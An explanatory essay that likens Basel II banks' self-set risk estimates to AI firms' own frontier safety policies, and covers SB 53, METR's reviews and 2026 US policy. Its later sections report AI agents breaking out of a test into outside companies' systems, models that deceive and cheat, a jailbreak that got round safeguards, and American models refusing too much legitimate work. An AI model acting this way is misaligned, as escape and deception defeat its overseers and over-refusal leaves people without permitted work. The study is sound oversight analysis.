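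A recession can cause more defaults than an honest forecast predicted, so Behn and colleagues needed more than a comparison of predictions with defaults. They used the slow changeover to the new rules. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined the capital required for some of its loans but not others, though it had to report estimates for both. The researchers looked for companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, one using the new rules for that loan and the other still using fixed weights. Both banks were predicting whether the same company would default, but only the first could lower its capital requirement by predicting that default was unlikely.

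For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22–29% lower when they affected capital than when they did not. From 2008 to 2012, the banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8% for loans under the new rules, but 2.6% defaulted. For loans still under fixed weights, they predicted 2.6% and 2.2% defaulted. The recession can't explain the difference, because the banks underestimated defaults only on loans under the new rules.

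The errors were largest for the loans that banks rated safest. In the table, Behn and colleagues divide the loans under the new rules into four equal groups and recalculate the capital for each 100 of unsecured lending.

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital required on the bank's estimate | Capital required at the actual default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
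| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times as many | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Under the Basel formula, required capital rises fastest at low probabilities of default, so banks saved the most capital by lowering estimates that were already small. By a rough calculation, realistic estimates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

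Several findings suggest that the banks knew they were understating risk. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the new rules and 7.9% on other loans, though they reported the first group as safer. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower risk estimates for the same company. The evidence on interest is weaker than the rest because Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayment records, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

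Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply, a change supervisors would have noticed. The worst errors were in new loans, possibly because loan officers left out unfavourable impressions that do not appear in a company's accounts. The errors may also be innocent, because when several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model is too optimistic may offer the best terms and win the business. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but it does not explain why banks charged more for loans they had reported as safer.

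Regulators designed the reform to make banking safer, but it helped large banks, whose failure would do the most damage. Those that used their own models increased their lending by about 9% compared with the rest.

### Whether the banks captured the regulators

Critics often cite Basel II as a case of regulatory capture because large international banks lobbied for the right to use their own models and got it. *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (Kevin Young, 2012) examines that lobbying and finds that banks had extensive access to the Basel Committee but often failed to get what they wanted. The number of meetings a group has with regulators is therefore not a reliable measure of its power.

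Young's finding makes it hard to claim that the banks dictated the accord. It is weaker evidence that they had little influence, because some concessions matter more to banks than others. A bank that loses ten arguments over details but wins the right to use its own models may still be very pleased with the outcome.

Supervisors failed to notice the low estimates, and Behn and colleagues say their results are consistent with either capture or naivety. Supervisors assessed models one at a time, with little data on each, and did not see the interest rates on the loans. Checking whether a model is wrong about rare events also takes years. Behn and colleagues consider whether supervisors knew and kept quiet to encourage lending, but central bankers' later speeches suggest the problem surprised them.

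### What the Federal Reserve missed

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had more information about the financial system than almost anyone, and a large staff of economists to interpret it. Its main policy committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, publishes full transcripts of its meetings after five years. In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) used these transcripts to study why the committee was so slow to recognise the 2008 financial crisis. An earlier version of the study found surprisingly little recognition, as late as December 2007, that a serious crisis was brewing (summarised in Economic Sociology's *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis*, 2014).

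The crisis spread through several markets. Mortgage lenders had sold risky loans to financial firms, which bundled them into securities. Banks and other institutions held these securities and borrowed against them, often for only days at a time. When homeowners stopped paying, nobody knew which institutions would bear the losses, so their creditors stopped lending to any of them.

Committee members discussed parts of this, including house prices, but did not connect them. Fligstein and colleagues blame the members' shared outlook as macroeconomists. Macroeconomic theory at the time covered inflation, employment and spending in much more depth than the workings of financial firms. Someone thinking in those terms would expect a fall in house prices to reduce building and make consumers somewhat more cautious, and the committee could respond by cutting interest rates. Members also tended to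 interpret disturbing facts favourably.

Golub, Kaya and Reay counted words in the same transcripts for their paper *The Federal Reserve in the Run-Up to the 2008 Financial Crisis*. They report in VoxEU that in 2004–2006 the committee hardly mentioned collateralised debt obligations or credit default swaps, two of the instruments at the centre of the crisis, even as the markets for them grew rapidly. Mentions jumped in 2007, when the trouble had already started. The researchers describe the Fed as aware of the problems but largely unconcerned. This differs slightly from the failure Fligstein and colleagues describe, since an official can know a fact and still think it unimportant.

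It is harder to show that macroeconomics was why the Fed missed the crisis. Many bankers also missed it, though they had their own money at stake and no particular attachment to macroeconomic theory. Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve’s 2008 Meeting Transcripts* identifies five people at the Fed's meetings who broadly understood the situation in 2008, among them Janet Yellen, a macroeconomist, and William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's markets group. Their colleagues heard the warnings and had time to act on them, but the shared outlook probably made the danger harder to see and the warnings easier to discount.

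The committee had also prepared poorly for a crisis outside ordinary banking. The Levy Institute's *Lending Blind* (2015) concludes from the 2008 transcripts that members did not adequately understand shadow banks, which borrow and lend like ordinary banks but without the same regulation. The members had not considered how closely the fate of ordinary banks depended on shadow banks, and had to improvise once the system began to collapse.

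### Telling blindness from capture

Officials can go easy on an industry because it has influenced them or because their training keeps them from seeing the danger. To distinguish the two, it helps to ask where the officials' beliefs came from and whether their mistakes fit anyone's incentives. The Fed's economists had learned macroeconomics at universities and from one another. They seem to have been as calm in closed meetings as in public, and their calm did not save the banks, several of which collapsed. Industry influence is still possible, since committee members knew that historians would eventually read their words, and bankers had encouraged the view that markets could manage their own risks. But shared belief explains most of what is in the meeting transcripts.

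The German banks' mistakes look different because they were larger where the banks gained more from them. Honest errors would have been about as common in loans where the estimate did not affect capital requirements, so self-interest explains the banks' mistakes better. The supervisors may still have been sincere, but their faith in sophisticated models would have made them easier to mislead, because regulators who share an industry's belief in a method have less reason to look for ways the industry might abuse it.

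The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Limits on lobbying would not have improved the Fed committee's understanding of shadow banking, though more members with Dudley's knowledge of markets might have. Behn and colleagues doubt that handing banks' risk models to supervisors would help much, since banks would adapt their behaviour to those models too, so they favour simpler rules with less discretion. In 2017 the Basel Committee moved in that direction by agreeing that a bank's total risk-weighted assets under its own models should eventually be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard method. A bank whose loans all have a standard weight of 100% would then need at least 5.8 of capital for every 100 lent, however low its models rate the risk.

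## How AI companies' own safety policies became the model for rules

The first laws on frontier AI rely on companies' own safety policies. California, for example, makes the largest developers publish and follow a frontier safety policy, which sets out how the company tests its models and what safeguards it needs at set levels of dangerous capability. The company writes the policy, usually runs the tests, and can change the policy later. Large banks had a similar role under the Basel II rules, when they used their own models to work out how much capital they needed. Lawmakers took the idea of frontier safety policies from the industry, which had got it from a nonprofit.

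### From a nonprofit's idea to state law

In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that AI companies make a conditional promise. If tests showed that a model could do a certain dangerous thing, the company would put certain protections in place before going any further. Nobody knew when models would become dangerous, so a ban might come years too early, and a law written after a disaster would come too late. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can all accept a conditional promise, because a company whose models never become dangerous never has to add the protections.

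Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It modelled its safety levels on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and promised to pause training if its protections fell behind its models. METR explained the general idea in a post a week after Anthropic's policy came out. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published policies by December 2025.

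All 12 companies' safety policies described safeguards for releasing models. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The policies most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Most companies left out the present harms that critics of the safety community put first, though such policies can include them, as Cohere and NVIDIA showed by covering illegal discrimination.

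Governments soon adopted the format. The EU's AI Act already required companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 set out how to do this. Companies can sign the code or show another way that they comply with the Act. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois passed a transparency law in 2026.

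SB 53 requires companies to address topics close to METR's list of what the policies had in common: thresholds, safeguards, protection of the model's weights from theft, accountability and regular updates. The main omission is a duty to say when the company would stop. Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, the version that became law, mostly requires large developers to do what several of them were already doing and to be honest about it.

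At least one AI company says it wanted a stronger law, even though SB 53 looks like a victory for the companies. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor", though he was defending the company's record at the time. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised Newsom, had also asked for more. They recommended "trust but verify" and named outside evaluation as one of the key ways to verify. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to let them test anything.

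### One clause in a policy and in two sets of rules

Most of these policies center on capability thresholds. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared with others in 2025, a model crossed one threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to meet a higher standard of security and protection against misuse. The European code and SB 53 contain the same idea without the specifics.

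| | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | European code of practice | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | A stated level of help with making a weapon | Measurable risk tiers based on capability, at least one of which the model has not reached | Thresholds for spotting capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Who chooses the level | Anthropic | The company | The company |
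| What follows | Safeguards listed in the policy | The company must judge the risk acceptable before going ahead | The company must describe its safeguards and do what it described |
| Penalty for a breach | None in law | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

California's most important addition is the duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the policy. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own policy risked only embarrassment. The law also requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and to publish a justification within 30 days of any major change to the policy, and it protects whistleblowers. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and puts a new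 AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

California's law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework sets the bar at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. The law therefore made companies consider much smaller disasters than OpenAI had chosen to, but it let each company decide which capabilities could lead to one.

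Companies set their risk thresholds differently. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could cross one company's threshold but not the other's, and both companies would be complying with California law.

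### Why the laws also count computation

Someone has to decide which companies need a policy at all, and for this legislators mostly use the amount of computation that went into training a model. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

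| Rule | Training operations | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The law presumes systemic risk, and the strictest duties apply |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The company reports to the federal government |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, most of them only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million |

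A company can estimate this figure before training starts, and an official can check it without deciding what counts as dangerous. The figure is crude, like the fixed risk weights that banks used before Basel II, but nobody can lower it by interpreting a test result optimistically.

The amount of computation used to train a model is also only loosely connected to danger. As methods improve, companies can get the same capability from less computation, and a small model trained on a stronger one's answers can gain some of its skills with little computation. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to prepare to replace both the threshold number and the measure it is based on. California has told its technology department to recommend updates every year from 2027.

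### Amodei's case for testing with force behind it

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic asked only for transparency at first. In 2023 and 2024 it seemed clear that models might one day help someone make biological weapons, but it was unclear how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the main risk. If companies had to disclose their tests and safety incidents, legislators could use what they learned to write a better law. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law for this reason.

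Amodei thinks the time for the better law has come, mainly because of what Mythos showed about hacking. The mandatory outside tests he now proposes would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The first three resemble dangers in the 2023 paper that defined frontier AI, while automated research replaces disinformation. Either a public agency or private firms that the government licenses and inspects could do the testing. The government could block a model or reverse its release only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and the law would need protections against political favouritism.

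Under SB 53, California's law, a company that finds its model dangerous consults its own policy and makes the final decision itself. Amodei's proposal would instead require the company to convince someone who could refuse. Anthropic would give up some control over its products, although its competitors would too.

Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The FAA is a slightly awkward example because it let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes then crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. An agency that can ground a plane still has to know when to do so, and the FAA depended on Boeing for much of that knowledge.

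A power to block deployment would also do little about the fourth risk, automated AI research, unless the law counted internal use as deployment. This research happens inside the company, often with models that the public can't use yet, so a developer could already be using a model to build the next one before regulators could block it. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them just before release is not enough.

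By October, critics were comparing the essay with a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin thought the draft set an "enormously high bar" for officials who wanted to block a model. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act. He doubted it was better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better.

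### What governments and the public gained

Copying the companies' policies was fast. California had a law two years after Anthropic's first policy, and its legislators didn't have to invent tests for a technology few of them understood. They could also estimate the cost of compliance, since several companies were already paying it. A legislature that started from scratch in 2023 might easily have focused on the wrong dangers, as Amodei feared, or required tests that the next generation of models made useless.

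The policies also led the companies to publish information that outsiders would not otherwise have had. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's misaligned models to be very low but "not fully negligible", and was released alongside METR's review. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted two admissions in the 186-page August 2026 edition of the company's risk report. Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and for 11 months it had overlooked a gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse. The report also describes an instance of AI agents working unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing a good deal that it didn't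 have to.

The voluntary policy deserves more of that credit than the law, since SB 53 requires much less detail. But it is evidence against the suspicion that safety policies are only for show, as is OpenAI's conduct that same month. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that the company had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed large advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework and the only one that requires safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, OpenAI still planned a wide release. Unlike the German banks, it had reported a risk at the level that placed the heaviest burden on it.

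### Who sets the threshold and marks the test

One good decision by OpenAI doesn't show that its rules required it. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) went through the April 2025 version of the framework clause by clause to separate what it requires from what it only requests or allows. They found that it prioritizes testing for only three of the 24 kinds of AI risk in a catalogue compiled at MIT, and does not strictly require any test. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members, pays for its work, and can reject its advice or decide without it.

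The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. Coggins and colleagues discount this because, they say, Altman helps lead the board committee responsible for safety. They rely on an announcement from May 2024, but Altman left the committee that September. Their complaint that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file" is also out of date, because SB 53 has since made it illegal under state law for a large developer to break its published policy. But OpenAI's policy allows the chief executive to overrule the advisers, so a law that enforces the policy does not prevent this.

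The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that overall risk won't rise much, and stay more protective than the rival. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a similar provision at Anthropic. A company has reason to want such a clause, since holding back alone may lose it customers without making anyone safer. But if every company has one, the most careless company influences the standard for all the others. Mengesha proposes that companies and governments file their planned responses to particular emergencies with a public registry, so that each would know in advance what the others intended to do.

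Companies can also rewrite a policy before its strictest requirements apply to them. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which replaced the one in the table, dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. Anthropic also wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin calls weaker and says has no binding provisions on internal use of models. SB 53 probably encouraged this separation, because a company that the state can fine for breaking its published promises has a reason to promise the state as little as possible and keep its more ambitious goals in another document. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

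Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) opens by listing changes to the policy since the previous edition, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company reviews the reports. Revising a threshold isn't suspicious in itself, because the old one may have been badly drawn. But it matters who decides, and Anthropic changed the thresholds, tested the models and judged the results itself.

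METR disagreed with some of those judgments. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

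In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also agreed that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. If the reviewers are right, the conclusion that the risk is low will become less reliable as the models improve, even if Anthropic changes nothing else.

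None of this shows that Anthropic skewed its results as the German banks did. Researchers could check the banks' estimates against real defaults, but they have no similar record of AI catastrophes. A company could therefore be too optimistic for years, sincerely or otherwise, before anyone could prove it, so outside evaluators need access to its evidence and reasoning.

### Evaluators and bank examiners

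METR used to have little control over what it could say. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had praised independent assessment as a way to validate safety claims. For the October review of misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed it without removing anything.

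Terms for outside evaluators improved that month, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access much like an employee's. It compared such evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic had just signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

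| | Examiners at a large bank | METR at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to be there | Comes from law | Comes from Anthropic, which can withdraw it |
| Access | Any records they need | Similar to an employee's |
| Publication | Findings mostly stay secret | METR publishes, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Power | Can order changes and restrict the bank's business | None |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, and that the comparison with banking could mislead people into believing that real oversight exists. METR has too few people, and Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with lab employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. People also move between the two organisations.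 For example, Benton (2026) announced a move from Anthropic to METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

The criticism about authority is correct. The one about independence is harder to judge, because METR has been blunt about Anthropic's reports even when the company could have blocked publication. Benton left to hold companies to account and brought the skills along. But METR and Anthropic's safety staff share many beliefs about which dangers matter, and an evaluator is less likely to question an assumption it shares. An outsider who cared most about discrimination or jobs would probably examine different things.

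A difficulty with the new arrangement soon appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic allowed METR to state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, particularly to anyone who fears a race, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR did publish a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss, and it had warned that much of the hidden material was open to several interpretations. Bank examiners also keep what they learn confidential, but they have the authority to act on it, which METR does not.

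Even supervisors with legal power can defer too much to the companies they oversee. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim reported in 2009 that examiners had often deferred to the banks where they worked, and that some of their colleagues thought the examiners had begun to adopt the bankers' views within weeks. METR's six staff at Anthropic will be under similar pressure, but they publish their findings, so outsiders have a better chance of noticing if they give in.

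## When governments followed AI leaders and when they did not

METR's staff work inside Anthropic because the company invited them. In September 2026 Amodei called on governments to make every frontier company accept such evaluators. By early December the American government had not required this, though six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the president that calls for outside evaluators. For much of the year, as in this case, AI leaders warned of a danger and proposed a remedy, and federal officials took up the warning but chose a different remedy.

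Comparing what AI leaders asked for with what governments did shows the leaders' influence only where officials would otherwise have acted differently. If a president who dislikes regulation signs a voluntary pledge that a chief executive drafted, the chief executive may have changed little beyond the wording. If the same president had accepted a limit on the speed of AI progress, the decision would be hard to explain without the influence of the people who asked for it.

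| Date | What AI leaders asked for | Who backed it | What the US government did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | An agency to license the most capable models | Altman | Biden ordered developers to report on their largest models; Congress created no agency |
| June 2025 | No ban on state AI laws without a federal law in their place | Amodei, along with governors and senators of both parties | The Senate removed the ban, 99–1 |
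| June 2026 | A way for countries to pause together; compulsory outside tests | Anthropic and Amodei | Asked for voluntary reviews before release; restricted Anthropic's own models for 18 days |
| July 2026 | Support for international tools to pace AI development | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | Met the leading labs about a voluntary framework and kept it private |
| 12 September 2026 | Evaluators inside every frontier company, limits on the pace of progress, talks with China | Amodei, with short endorsements from Altman and Musk | Signed an accord that includes outside evaluators; set up an incident hotline with China; set no limit on pace |
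| 29 September 2026 | Voluntary internal and external controls | Zuckerberg and Huang, then six companies | Trump signed the same day, with no penalties or timetable |
| November 2026 | A federal law with five parts, one of them a speed limit on AI that improves itself | Amodei | No such law by early December |

### A programme that did not survive an election

Lab leaders had their best access in 2023, the year of the Downing Street meeting, the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order. The American programme was still growing in July 2024, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) listed new frameworks from NIST, the federal standards agency, and guidelines on preventing the misuse of advanced models. But the programme consisted mostly of orders, guidance and voluntary commitments. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Trump could drop much of the programme on his own authority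 in January 2025.

The officials and their advisers, who now included the investor David Sacks, had changed that January, but the evidence about AI risk was the same as in December. By September Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was promoting a "light-touch" framework. Under it, companies could ask for waivers from certain federal regulations for two years at a time, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The labs and their allies lost influence when the people they had persuaded left, as the arms controllers had under Reagan.

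Trump's side didn't always win. In mid-2025 Republicans proposed a measure to stop states from regulating AI. Amodei publicly opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. But Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* describes resistance from governors and senators of both parties, who had their own reasons to protect state powers. The vote is therefore weak evidence of Amodei's influence.

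Congress could also act on AI when it wanted to. That spring it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The House passed it 409–2. Deepfake pornography was one of the present harms that critics of the frontier agenda wanted governments to put first. It had identifiable victims, and legislators could help them without settling any dispute about the future of AI.

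### Mythos opens doors

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed what Claude Mythos Preview could do. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, briefed the government, and worked with key companies to fix the flaws.

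Officials responded within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell reportedly called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the risk (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). The following week, Boak and O'Brien reported that the president's chief of staff would meet Amodei (*White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). The White House called its meeting with Anthropic "productive and constructive", but when reporters asked Trump about it, he said "I have no idea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says*, 2026).

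Amodei was an unlikely guest of this administration, and its officials had not adopted his view that AI might escape human control. They reacted to a narrower claim that other people could check. If Anthropic reports a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can confirm it, and a bank that uses the browser has an immediate problem whatever its directors think about superintelligence. Amodei got access this time because of what his company had built and found, whereas lab leaders in 2023 had relied more on their standing as experts.

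In early June Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit models voluntarily for federal review. The order provides for this review up to 30 days before a company releases a model to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). This was a change for an administration that had begun by revoking Biden's order.

The government soon went much further with one company, Anthropic. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces a letter in which five Democratic senators set out the dates. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models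 for everyone. The government cited an undisclosed security concern, which was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. A few trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

The order considered users' nationality, which matters if the fear is foreign spies and hackers but is irrelevant if the fear is that a model might act against its operators. The Commerce Department had accepted the labs' claim that these models were dangerous and applied it to the administration's existing worry about foreign adversaries.

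That same month, Amodei had proposed letting government block models, but after outside testing and under a law with protections against political favouritism. The department used its power to block without such testing or protections. Anthropic's warnings had helped make the danger believable, and the company then had to negotiate privately for 18 days to get its products back.

### The breach and the petition

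On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and into outside companies' systems. Members of Congress had bills ready almost at once. The same day, Senator Mark Warner announced a package that would require testing of the most advanced models before deployment (Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026)). Two days later a House member introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* presented that bill as a response to the breach (Baeza Garcia (2026)). The FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for developers, came out the same day as the House bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* noted that its sponsors had taken it from a broader bill (Baeza Garcia (2026)).

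A legislative package takes more than an afternoon to write, so Warner must have prepared his before OpenAI's announcement. The breach probably gave legislators a better moment to propose ideas they already had, but on 17 September Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor for a vote.

Employees of the AI companies published their own statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do research on their own successors. It did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories and said that they didn't want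 a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with help from a third party.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A GitHub user's copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Because three-quarters came from two companies, the list is weak evidence of what most people at Google or Meta think. Still, senior scientists at rival companies had endorsed the same policy aim and the same causal belief, that AI research done by AI could advance faster than humans could control it. Haas's definition requires both, and lab leaders had not come this close to agreeing on a policy aim before.

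AI leaders went to the government because they feared that a lab that slowed down alone might lose out to one that didn't. A body with authority over every lab, and a way to check that they all slowed down, could remove that fear.

The petition's supporters had access to government. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, and that OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The result was a voluntary framework that the government did not publish, according to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The petition was about the pace of AI development. A security review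 before release can catch a dangerous model, but it doesn't control how fast a company builds the next one.

### Two arguments from China

Officials who rejected a slowdown usually gave China as the reason. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Bessent had rushed to warn the banks about Mythos in April, so he evidently believed that AI could be dangerous, but he thought falling behind would be worse.

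The five Democratic senators used the same rivalry with China to argue for regulation. In their letter of 4 August, they wrote that sudden, unexplained restrictions make American models look unreliable and push customers towards Chinese ones. They said the share price of one blacklisted Chinese lab roughly doubled after the June order. They also said the company that OpenAI's agents breached had to use a Chinese model to respond to the breach, because American models refused too much of the work. They wanted Congress to write clear rules so that companies would know what was allowed.

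Fear of China explains why almost nobody in Washington wanted the United States to slow AI development alone. It explains less well why there was no law requiring AI models to be tested, since such a law could apply the same published test to every American model without delaying any of them much.

### Amodei asks for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) said that companies must slow how fast they make models more capable, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that agents had behaved badly enough in the July breach that a more capable group of them could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

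The essay also explains why Amodei had not supported a pause in 2023. He thought then that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to show the problems that mattered. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Haas would hope for this sort of revision, since Amodei names what changed and draws a new conclusion from it. The revision also rests on events at AI companies that outsiders can only partly see.

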